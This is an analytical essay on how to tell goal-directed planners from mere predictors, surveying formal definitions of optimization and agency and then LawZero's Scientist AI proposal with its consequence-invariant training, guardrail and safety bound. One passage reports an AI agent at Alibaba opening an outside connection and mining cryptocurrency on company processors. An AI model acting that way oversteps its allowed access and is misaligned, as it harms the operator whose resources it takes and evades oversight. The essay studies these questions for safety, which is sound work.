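No definition that uses only these inputs can distinguish a theory-finder from a planner. Looking inside the program doesn't help either, so Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an internal search with an explicit objective, also classifies both programs the same way.

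Someone could object that the theory-finder may have no ordering of the right kind, because Yudkowsky's ordering is supposed to represent preferences and ranking codes by probability isn't a preference. But then the auditor has to know which orderings are preferences before applying the definition, and the auditor was hoping to learn that from the definition.

A more practical objection is that the two scores usually come from different calculations. A theory's score depends on how well it fits recorded data, while a plan's score depends on a prediction of what the action would do. An auditor could often notice this by reading the code. This clue is useful, but it comes from outside the four inputs, and it is missing in the lock example, where one table of scores serves both purposes.

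### Drawing the boundary wider

Flint's best reply would again be that we have drawn the system too small, because it leaves out the lock that the planner affects.

Suppose we connect the planner to a robot arm. The robot draws a code from the posterior, tries it, and repeats until the box opens. It succeeds within 100 attempts 87% of the time, and it always succeeds eventually. It stores the working code, so if someone shuts and locks the box, the robot opens it again. The lock, robot and computer together form an optimizing system whose target is an open box. Suppose instead that the theory-finder just stores its posterior on a disk. The box stays shut, and if someone changes the switches, nothing changes them back, so the wider boundary does separate these two systems.

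However, the test separates them because only one has a robot. If we disconnect the arm and store the planner's output on a disk, the box stays shut, because a stored plan has no more effect on it than a stored theory. Even a connected planner can fail the test if it enters one code and then shuts down, because nothing will reopen the box after someone locks it.

The comparison changes again when a person acts on the theory. Suppose the theory-finder prints "code 1, probability 50%", and a burglar reads it. The burglar tries code 1, works through the other plausible codes if that fails, and comes back if someone locks the box. The burglar, computer and box form an optimizing system with the same target as the robot's. If the owner reads the printout instead, the owner may see that the wear reveals the code and change it. That system's target is a closed box, even though the program and its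 output are the same.

This supports part of Flint's reply. The target comes from the reader, so replacing the burglar with the owner reverses the target. If we replaced the people standing near the robot, the robot would still try to open the box. The wider boundary therefore gives sensible answers about a *deployment*, meaning a program together with whatever acts on its output. But an auditor who must judge the theory-finder before anyone knows who will use it still gets no single classification.

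### Engine, object and target

Flint describes two further properties that might help, *duality* and *retargetability*. A system has high duality if we can divide it into two parts, one of which optimizes the other. A robot moving a vase has high duality, while a tree has none because no part of it grows the rest. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target, as with the variational program earlier. According to *The ground of optimization*, the robot is highly retargetable and a ball in a valley isn't, and such changes may point toward something like the concept of an agent.

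A sampler has high duality. Its engine is the code and the table of scores, and its object is the memory cell that holds the current item. The chain recovers if we overwrite the cell, but it may not if we damage the engine. For example, reversing the comparison in the accept step makes the chain favour improbable items. It then spends 99.99% of its time among the 1,007 poor items. These make up 98% of the list, so the chain no longer has a small target set.

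It is also highly retargetable. If we swap the scores of items 1 and 500, the chain's new target set is item 500 and the same sixteen others. The set is the same size, and the chain returns to it just as quickly. This holds whether the items are codes that might be correct or codes the robot might enter, so a harmless program for examining locks has both properties to the same degree as a planner.

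Retargetability is more informative when we apply it to the wider system. If we swap the two scores inside the robot that keeps trying, its chance of opening the box within 100 attempts falls from 87% to 37%. Its target is still an open box, since it continues until the box opens. To change the target, we must edit its stopping condition. An engineer could use this method to find the part of a deployed system that sets its goal. The method requires the robot and the lock, though, so it has the same limitation as the wider boundary.

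In a review of Flint's essay, Vanessa Kosoy proposes learning as the missing ingredient. An agent, on this account, can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, Kosoy argues, a theory of dangerous optimization would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI. The lock robot meets the condition better than a machine that always enters code 1, because it can examine the wear on any lock of the same type. But the theory-finder does the learning, and it can learn without steering anything. Learning can therefore distinguish an agent from a bacterium, but the auditor must still determine whether the program steers.

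### Active inference and the denial of a sharp line

Some neuroscientists would say that the auditor is looking for a boundary that doesn't exist. *Active inference*, a theory that Karl Friston developed, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce one quantity, the *variational free energy*. For a distribution $q$ over the state of the world and an observation $o$, it is

$$F(q, o) = D\big(q\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid o)\big) - \ln P(o)$$

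This is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed. An organism can reduce it by changing its beliefs, by changing its model or, according to *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026), by changing the world and therefore what it observes.

The theory needs no separate representation of goals. *Hierarchical Active Inference* explains that the value of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability, so an organism "wants" whatever observations are probable under its model. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* uses the same approach to model how the brain plans a route, encoding the destination as a prior preference over future observations. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that separating belief from desire is unnecessary and that desire is a kind of inference.

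Suppose an agent's model gives a 99% probability to seeing the box open, but the agent looks and sees that it is shut. The second term of the free energy is then $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats. Perception can reduce the first term to zero by making $q$ the correct posterior, but no change of belief can lower the total below 4.6. The agent can lower it further only by opening the box, which changes the observation $o$ and brings the second term down to 0.01. A forecaster uses the same formula, but it has already received its data, so $o$ is fixed and only the first term can change.

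Another reply is that active inference uses two quantities, because agents in many versions choose actions by minimizing *expected* free energy, a separate score for future observations. This reply is weaker, since *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes a version based on Langevin dynamics in which a single quantity drives both perception and action. The difference between the two terms doesn't depend on which version we use.

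Psychologists have made a related criticism. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that explaining behaviour requires states with opposite *directions of fit*: beliefs, which should change to match the world, and desires, which are satisfied when the world changes to match them. *Active inference and speech motor control* identifies a problem for any theory that uses one prediction as both belief and desire. While someone moves an arm, the prediction would have to represent where the arm is, and so be updated by sensory input, but also where the arm should be, and so be held fixed despite that input. People need both representations to correct their movements as they make them.

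Some defenders of active inference accept the distinction. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), which Friston co-wrote, encodes beliefs in the posterior over hidden states and desires in the prior over observations, so an agent can believe that the box is shut while preferring it open. The distinction is hardest to draw for an action in the world whose immediate purpose is to improve a belief, because it belongs partly to each side. In the paper's simulations, an agent in a T-shaped maze can go left or right, where it finds either cheese or a shock, or visit a cue that reveals which side has the cheese. It visits the cue first, even when it plans only one step ahead, because the information has value in itself.

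How an agent stores its preferences also matters to the auditor. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with Levine's approach. Levine adds a variable for success to an otherwise unbiased model of the world, so an auditor can remove the variable and examine the forecasts that remain. Active inference biases the model itself toward preferred observations, so an auditor who finds a 99% probability that the box will be open can't tell from the number whether it is a forecast or a goal. The number will look like a good forecast if the agent is connected to the lock, because the agent will open the box, but it will look like a bad one if the agent is disconnected, because the box will usually stay shut.

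## Definitions of agency that ask what the output changes

An auditor who can't tell whether a program's output is a forecast or a goal could change how the output affects the world and see whether the output changes in response. Flint's and Yudkowsky's definitions of optimization don't use this information, but several definitions of agency do in some form. The papers that propose those definitions don't discuss samplers, so the verdicts on samplers below are inferences from the definitions.

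### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit counts as an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't count, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

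To make this testable, "Discovering Agents" uses a causal model with two layers. *Object-level variables* record what happens, and each has a *mechanism variable* that sets how it depends on its causes. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The variables are the direction it chooses ($D$), where it ends up ($X$) and whether it gets the cheese ($U$). The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to learn this, it starts choosing left, so changing the mechanism of $U$ has changed the mechanism of $D$.

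That response is not enough to make $D$ a decision and $U$ its goal. Two conditions must also hold:

1. The mechanism of $D$ still responds to the mechanism of $U$ when $U$ has no further effects.
2. The mechanism of $D$ stops responding when $D$ has no effects.

The first condition excludes things that matter only as a means to something else. The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. The second condition excludes anything that responds for a reason unrelated to its own effects.

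The theory-finder from the lock example fails the second condition. Suppose a robot arm enters whatever code either the theory-finder or the planner outputs. Both programs recalculate their scores when we tell them about a change to the lock or the arm.

| Experiment | Theory-finder | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire the lock so that every switch must be in the opposite position | Outputs the opposite codes | Outputs the opposite codes |
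| Disconnect the arm, then rewire the lock | Outputs the opposite codes | Picks at random, before and after the rewiring |
| Make the arm set every switch the wrong way | No change | Outputs the opposite codes to compensate |

Once we disconnect the arm, every plan has the same chance of success, so the planner's posterior returns to the uniform prior and no longer depends on the wiring. The theory-finder's output still depends on the wiring because the theory-finder is built to identify the correct code. The planner's output is therefore a decision with the open box as its goal, while the theory-finder's output is not a decision, whether or not an arm is attached.

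The two programs give an ordinary arm the same codes with the same probabilities, so none of the earlier definitions could make this distinction. The renaming argument doesn't apply, because the test also takes as input what each program would do if the arm worked differently.

### Frozen programs and their designers

The test gives a worse answer if the programs can't recalculate. A planner with a fixed table of scores keeps entering the old codes after we rewire the lock, so it doesn't count as an agent, even though it opens many boxes when the wiring stays the same. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of result. They don't count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. They also say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training stops, although the training process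 is.

They suggest including the process that created the system. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. This reasonably explains where simple systems get their goals, but it makes the auditor's job harder. The theory-finder's designers would also have built it differently if users read its printout from right to left, so the theory-finder and its design process also form an agent, whose goal is accuracy.

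One of the paper's own examples, *actor-critic* reinforcement learning, contains such a predictor. The actor chooses actions using the critic's estimates of the reward each action will bring. The test labels the critic's estimate a decision and the estimate's accuracy a utility. This doesn't make the critic dangerous, but Kenton and colleagues warn against analysing it alone. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when the actor and critic together clearly are.

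*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts the definition into "functional agency", which replaces the yes-or-no answer with a description of how a system chooses actions, models their results and adapts. A heating system with fixed temperature thresholds doesn't adapt. A robotic gripper can model how its force moves an object and update its policy after each success or failure. Under this definition, the theory-finder could have an excellent model of the lock and still have no model of what its own output does.

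### The memory cell as a world

The classification also depends on which variables we include in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the utility if we leave out correctness instead.

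The choice of variables can change whether a sampler counts as an agent. For example, a Metropolis chain with no connection to anything outside the computer can be modeled with two variables, the hypothesis in memory and its score. The mechanism of the hypothesis is then the long-run distribution of the chain's position.

This distribution depends on the score table, since swapping two of the scores changed it. If we give every hypothesis the same score, the distribution becomes uniform, and raising or lowering that common score has no effect. Both conditions therefore hold, so the isolated sampler is an agent in a world that consists of one memory cell.

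A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly asked whether this definition makes gradient descent an agent over the parameters it adjusts. The reply was that it does, but that this is far from what people normally mean by an agent.

We can't dismiss the result just because samplers don't always choose the best option. The proof that the procedure labels every variable correctly assumes that agents maximize expected utility, which a sampler with $h_1$ in memory only half the time does not do. But the experiments would come out the same way without the proof, and Kenton and colleagues note that their procedure can produce false positives when its assumptions fail.

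They advise choosing variables that represent the aspects of the environment we care about. An auditor who follows this advice will include the box, leave out the memory cell, and get the sensible answers in the table above. But the auditor has already decided that the box is what matters, which is part of what we hoped to settle with a definition.

### Whether a goal gives the shorter description

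The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we should treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* is a goal plus a rate of error in pursuing it. Averaging over all devices gives a probability $M_d$ for the observed outputs, averaging over all agents gives $M_g$, and equal priors then lead to

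$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it, and each agent's goal was one of the balloons. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the path, so a lower value means a better description.

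| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly match intuition. Even the slow route to the blue balloon looks goal-directed, because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The path that switches balloons counts as an agent's only if agents may change goals. Without that allowance, the agent description scores 92.1 (lower is better), which is worse than the device description. The random path is 92% likely to come from a device.

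Suppose we watch the planner on many different locks, each with wear that gives the usual pattern of probabilities. The description "it draws a code from the posterior" takes 3.96 bits per lock, the entropy of the posterior. The description "it tries to open the box" predicts plan 1. Orseau and colleagues' agents spread their errors evenly over the other options, so the best error rate is one half, and this description takes 6.0 bits per lock. After 20 locks, the mechanical description is shorter by about 41 bits. The planner is therefore a device, although it opens the box far more often than random codes would.

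The isolated theory-finder counts as a device by a wider margin. Nothing it outputs affects the box, so every output serves the goal of opening it equally well. This goal therefore predicts a random code, which takes 10 bits to encode. But if we allow goals about the output itself, explaining the output as an attempt to report the most probable code takes 6.0 bits, the same as for the planner.

The planner's classification depends heavily on the model of error. If we assume instead that an agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to its chance of success, the goal description also takes 3.96 bits. The two descriptions then tie, and the classification depends on which takes fewer words to state. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a similarly close case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

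The amount of evidence for agency also depends on how we measure simplicity. If we measure it by program length, we can always describe an agent as a device that contains a planning program and a goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planning program. Penalizing computing time removes this limit, but the penalty doesn't count the agent description's planning, so almost anything might look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal.

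Kenton and colleagues object that the method is based only on a system's actual behaviour, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also can't assess a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because one bit of behaviour can't be described any more briefly.

### How well a utility function predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) combine Dennett's idea with a causal model in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They point out that we can draw Kenton and colleagues' mouse example with or without mechanism variables, and that the earlier test finds an agent only with them. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses an ordinary causal model and gives a number instead of a yes or no.

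To calculate it, we choose a utility function $U$ and ask what behaviour it predicts at every level of competence. At each level, the prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves a given expected utility. For a single decision with $n$ options, this gives option $d$ a probability $\pi_\beta(d)$ proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}$, where a larger $\beta$ means greater competence. The score of the actual behaviour $\pi$ is

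$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The score is how much better the goal predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Unlike Wentworth's bits, the score doesn't change when we rescale the utilities. A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative.

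MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal without wind blowing it over a cliff. They varied how often the agent moved at random, and measured its goal-directedness toward the reward it was meant to pursue and toward the utility function that best predicted its behavior. With 10% random moves, the scores were 2.4 and 26.1 nats respectively, and with 90% they were 0.008 and 0.09. A score for one particular goal can therefore greatly understate how goal-directed a system is.

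A second test enlarged the goal from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the intended reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the success was deliberate. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed at about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal still explained its behavior well.

For the auditor, the most important property is the theorem that a program's score for $U$ is exactly zero if its output has no causal influence on $U$. The table shows how this applies to the lock, with the posterior sampler as the behaviour and a maximum score of 6.9 nats.

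| What the utility depends on | Theory-finder, output stored on disk | Planner with robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the box opens | 0 | 2.9 |
| Whether the output code is correct | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| The output itself | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The first row gives the auditor the distinction we have been looking for. The second row shows that the theory-finder is as goal-directed about being right as the planner is about opening the box. The 4.2 nats in the last row equal the earlier information gain of 6.04 bits, because every distribution of outputs has a utility function over outputs that predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this, writing that it "would not be very insightful" to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text.

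The measure fails when someone acts on the forecast. If a burglar enters the code that the theory-finder prints, the printout influences the box, and the theory-finder's score for opening it rises from 0 to 2.9 nats, even though the program hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues' test handles this case correctly, because the theory-finder would print the same codes whatever the burglar did with them.

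MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. It does so in the lock example. Suppose the burglar misreads the instructions and sets every switch the wrong way, and the opposites of the best seventeen codes are all poor ones. The theory-finder's score for opening the box then falls below 0.02 nats, while a planner that learned of the mistake would output the opposite codes and keep its score of 2.9 nats. This combined test seems the best criterion so far, although it requires the auditor to experiment on the burglar as well as the program.

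### Steering a world not known in advance

Kosoy's requirement that an agent must learn as well as optimize, so that it can steer worlds it doesn't know in advance, underlies reinforcement learning theory. The usual way to make it precise there is *regret*. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in world $\mu$ after $T$ steps is

$$R_\mu(T) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T u_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T u_t\Big]$$

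which is how much utility the policy loses compared with the best policy for that world. A policy learns a class of worlds if $R_\mu(T)/T$ approaches zero in every one of them.

A general-purpose sampler that handles any dataset seems to qualify easily. Suppose one of the 1,024 hypotheses generates a long stream of observations, and the program predicts each observation by averaging over its current posterior. The program assigns the whole stream at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. Its total log loss is therefore at most 10 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the true hypothesis from the start, however long the stream. As the stream grows, the extra loss per observation goes to zero, whichever of the 1,024 hypotheses is true.

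This shows that the sampler learns, but it doesn't steer. The utility here is the accuracy of its predictions, and the observations would have been the same without it. If the utility depends on the box instead, an isolated sampler has zero regret, because no output stored on a disk could have done better. A rock also has zero regret, so regret alone is not enough. We also need Kosoy's requirement of steering, which means at least that some outputs lead to better results than others.

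Under that requirement, the isolated sampler fails no matter how wide a range of datasets it can handle. A sampler connected to the arm can pass only if it also learns from the results. A planner that makes one attempt at each new lock succeeds 26% of the time, while always choosing the most likely code succeeds 50% of the time. If the wear never becomes more informative, the planner's regret grows by 0.24 with every lock.

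If the sampler keeps trying the same lock, rules out each code that fails, and draws the next from the updated posterior, it is doing *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for learning by trial and error. It needs about 58 attempts on average, compared with 56 for trying the codes from most to least probable. Once the box opens, the correct code is identified, and the sampler makes no more failed attempts, however often someone relocks the box. The same posterior sampler becomes a learning agent when its output is connected to the lock and the lock's response is fed back into its data.

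Kosoy sets aside worlds that contain traps, where a single mistake causes permanent harm. If entering one wrong code destroyed the contents of the box, no program could safely learn the code by trial and error.

The criterion excludes some systems that matter to the auditor. A robot with the code for one box built in opens that box every time someone locks it, but it can't open any other box. Kosoy wants to exclude such cases, but the box's owner might still want the auditor to mention the robot.

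### Optimization at a distance

We can interpret a rock as wanting to do whatever it does. In *Optimization at a Distance*, Wentworth (2022) proposes to exclude such cases by counting only optimization of things far away. Two parts of a causal model are far apart if many layers of other variables lie between them. Someone planning a party, for example, acts now to affect an event separated from the planning by many intermediate states of the world.

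Wentworth considers an objection from dynamic programming. For any distant goal $u(X)$, we can define a utility over actions, $u'(A) = \mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid do(A)]$, where $do(A)$ means that we set the action from outside. A system that optimizes something far away therefore also optimizes something nearby. Wentworth replies that a system can optimize something nearby without optimizing anything far away, so the requirement can still exclude systems that optimize only their own actions.

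We can measure this in the lock example by calculating each stage's KL divergence from what would happen if the code were random. At the output, the posterior over codes has a divergence of 6.04 bits. At the box, the chance of opening is 26%, compared with 0.1% for a random code, which gives a divergence of 1.77 bits. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence can't increase from one stage to the next. For the isolated theory-finder, it falls from 6.04 bits at the output to 0 at the box.

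Unfortunately, Wentworth's distance also counts layers inside the computer. A Metropolis chain has one layer per step, so its position after 2,000 steps is far from the start of the run. The distance relies on the idea from *The Telephone Theorem* that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost over a long enough chain. After 2,000 steps, almost nothing remains of the sampler's starting hypothesis, but the score table stays intact in memory and still determines where the chain spends its time. Measured in layers, the table is optimizing something distant, even though everything happens on one chip.

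A planner built into the lock has the opposite problem. It might need only two or three layers to reach the bolt, although the bolt is what we care about. In the discussion under the post, Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself. Wentworth answered that such an agent would keep to its immediate surroundings and probably wouldn't matter. This is plausible for an agent that cares about its own memory, but not for one next to something valuable.

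Another commenter imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, and asked whether the rock was part of an optimizer. Wentworth replied that the post gives only necessary conditions and doesn't yet include a way to draw the boundary. In particular, it doesn't cover whether the optimization survives changes in the environment. The same question arises for the theory-finder and the burglar, and the distance alone isn't enough to settle it.

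Leon Lang asked about a laser beam that carries the text of the Bible into space. The beam preserves a great deal of information over an enormous distance, but it is unclear whether it optimizes anything. A widely read election forecast is a more practical case. It can affect millions of voters through a long chain of causes, whether the program selected it for its accuracy or for its effect on how people vote.

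## Training that ignores the consequences of predictions

To tell whether a program produced an election forecast for its accuracy or for its effect on voters, we can look at how its developers trained it. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, bases a safety argument on this idea. Its proposed Scientist AI is meant to predict the world without preferring any outcome, because its training never rewards a prediction for its effects.

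LawZero worries mainly about goals that no developer chose. Its *Goals Without Authors* gives the example of an AI agent at Alibaba that opened a connection to an outside server and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero traces such behaviour to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then reinforcement learning rewards them for pursuing goals effectively.

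### Predictor and Explainer

The Scientist AI learns from text that records who said what. If the lock's owner claims to have changed the code, the dataset states only that the owner said so, and the system has to infer whether the claim is true. The *Predictor* is a neural network that takes a question $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior probability. It can answer directly, or it can average over explanations that a second network, the *Explainer*, proposes:

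$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose we ask whether code 1 opens the lock. The Explainer might propose the statement "the wear comes from the current code, not an earlier one". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 60%, and gives code 1 an 80% probability of opening the lock if the statement is true and 5% if it is false, the weighted average is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 50\%$.

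All three methods of inference appear in this design.

| Step | Method | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Training the Predictor | Variational inference | Adjusts the network to lower a loss whose only minimum is the posterior |
| Averaging over explanations | Sampling | Draws the truth or falsehood of each proposed statement from the Predictor |
| Proposing explanations | Hypothesis search | Looks for a few relevant statements among an enormous number |

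The training is amortized, and the sampling uses separate draws instead of a Markov chain. The search step can cause errors that more sampling won't fix, because the average leaves out any explanation the Explainer never proposes, such as the owner having faked the wear.

Bengio and colleagues include the slower route because they expect direct answers to be inconsistent sometimes. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured this inconsistency in seven models without Scientist AI training, asking each one separately for the direct answer and for the probabilities in the sum. The two results differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, but by much more for some other models. In every model, larger differences were associated with larger errors.

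Averaging did not reliably correct those errors. On the questions with the largest gaps, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the averages had larger errors than the direct answers. Good explanations therefore help only if the Predictor can judge them well.

### Three parts of agency and a doubled weight

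*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three properties that come in degrees. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome in the world to another when nothing distinguished them beforehand. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn and reason. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, so LawZero wants to make the Scientist AI intelligent while limiting its affordances and goal-directedness.

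Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness with two classifiers. One learns by maximizing log-likelihood, and they argue that it has no preference because this objective follows naturally from making observations. The other gives one class double weight during training and does have a preference.

This works well for a predictor that can output any probability. If the correct probability of "yes" is $p$, log-likelihood training gives $p$, while doubling the weight on "yes" gives $2p/(1+p)$, so a 50% chance becomes 67%. But someone who started with prior odds twice as high would reach the same 67% from the same data. We can call the higher probability a preference only if we have already agreed on a neutral prior.

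The claim is harder to apply when the predictor can't represent the posterior. An example is the one-parameter family from the first section, which treats every hypothesis except $h_1$ alike. Here is what three ways of fitting it give for $h_1$, whose correct probability is 50%:

| Objective | Probability of $h_1$ |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, averaged over the posterior | 50% |
| The same, with double weight on $h_1$ | 67% |
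| Reverse KL divergence, the usual variational objective | 82% |

The usual variational objective contains no weights, yet it overstates the probability of $h_1$ more than an objective that deliberately favors $h_1$ does. Log-likelihood gives $h_1$ the right probability but gives the sixteen decent hypotheses a total of 0.8% instead of 40%.

Fornasiere and colleagues could reply that a family built around a different best hypothesis would have exaggerated that hypothesis instead, whereas the doubled weight would have stayed on $h_1$. This reply defends the objective but not the choice of family. If we keep the family built around $h_1$ and swap the posterior probabilities of $h_1$ and $h_{500}$, both unweighted objectives give $h_{500}$ about 0.1% instead of 50%. The predictor can report strong evidence for $h_1$ but never for $h_{500}$, and a developer could arrange this without changing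 any weights.

The mix of training questions also affects a predictor's answers. Suppose a predictor must give the same answer to two questions whose correct answers are 50% and 10%. Maximizing log-likelihood gives 30% if the questions count equally, and 37% if the first counts double. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. This would make no difference to a predictor that could match the posterior exactly, but it affects which questions a limited predictor answers worst. The priority is sensible, but it comes from the designers, not the observations.

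### What training may not use

LawZero calls its central requirement *consequence invariance*. Developers must not reward, penalize or rank a predictor for what happens when people use its answers, whether through the objective, the updates or the choice of which saved version to release. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. Developers may record what happened after a release and add it to the dataset for a later training run, but the dataset stays fixed during each run.

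Bengio and colleagues define this formally by relabelling the future. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin after deployment. If we swap heads and tails in every possible future, the past and the prior probabilities stay the same. Write $\sigma$ for any such relabelling and $\sigma Q$ for the predictor with its questions relabelled. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every $\sigma$,

$$T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = T(Q \to Q')$$

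where $T(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that a training step turns the predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. If training favoured predictors whose release leads to heads, it would treat a predictor and its relabelled version differently, and the equation would fail.

The exact posterior has the corresponding property, $P(\sigma y \mid \sigma x, D) = P(y \mid x, D)$, because each side is a ratio of two prior probabilities. The relabelling changes neither probability, since it preserves the prior and leaves the data $D$ unchanged. A trained predictor can lack this property even if its training has it. The variational program with two yes-or-no questions had a symmetric posterior, but it gave yes a probability of either 92% or 8%. If random starting values make these two results equally likely, the training is symmetric even though every predictor it produces favours one answer.

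An example from Bengio and colleagues shows what invariance would rule out in a trained predictor. A marker moves one step left or right each turn, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct. A predictor could steer the marker toward +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. An invariant predictor could not do this, because its forecasts must be consistent when left and right are swapped. Its forecasts at +1 and −1 must therefore add up to 100%, but the steering predictor's add up to 150%.

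An invariant predictor could still steer the marker toward 0 by forecasting 25% on the right and 75% on the left, because those forecasts add up to 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse.

### The safety bound

In the proposed system, a *guardrail* withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor that underestimates harm could get past its own check. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen threshold, as judged by the exact posterior. They then bound the probability that training produces one:

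1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss.
2. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
3. Assume that training multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band by at most $C$.
4. At any point in training, the dangerous fraction of each band is then at most $CR$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so

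$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C R$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If $C$ is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The theorem proves only the inequality. Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove that $R$ and $C$ are small, and they say that no one can compute either directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, then only a fraction $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$ of them make every one. This is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a neural network, the mistakes could easily be related.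 For example, a network that has learned to treat a reassuring tone as harmless might make all 10,000. If 1% of the band did so, $R$ would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors might be much more common if harmful errors hardly affect the loss.

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similar argument using the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins once in $10^{200}$ games. This is 664 bits of optimization power by Yudkowsky's measure, with random play as the baseline, and Bengio uses such a count as a score for agency. Agentic predictors are therefore very rare among random networks. But accurate predictors are also very rare, and training finds them because the loss guides it there, so the rarity of agentic predictors protects us only if nothing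 guides training toward them.

Consequence invariance removes the most direct form of guidance towards dangerous predictors, but these predictors could still share a feature that training favours for other reasons, and $C$ has to cover that possibility. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the argument by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that $R$ is small if it found many of them, but it could not confirm the claim.

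The bound leaves out several kinds of harm:

- misuse by people
- honest errors from too little data or computing power
- malicious prompts
- agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor
- interactions among several Predictors
- a prior or dataset that someone has rigged

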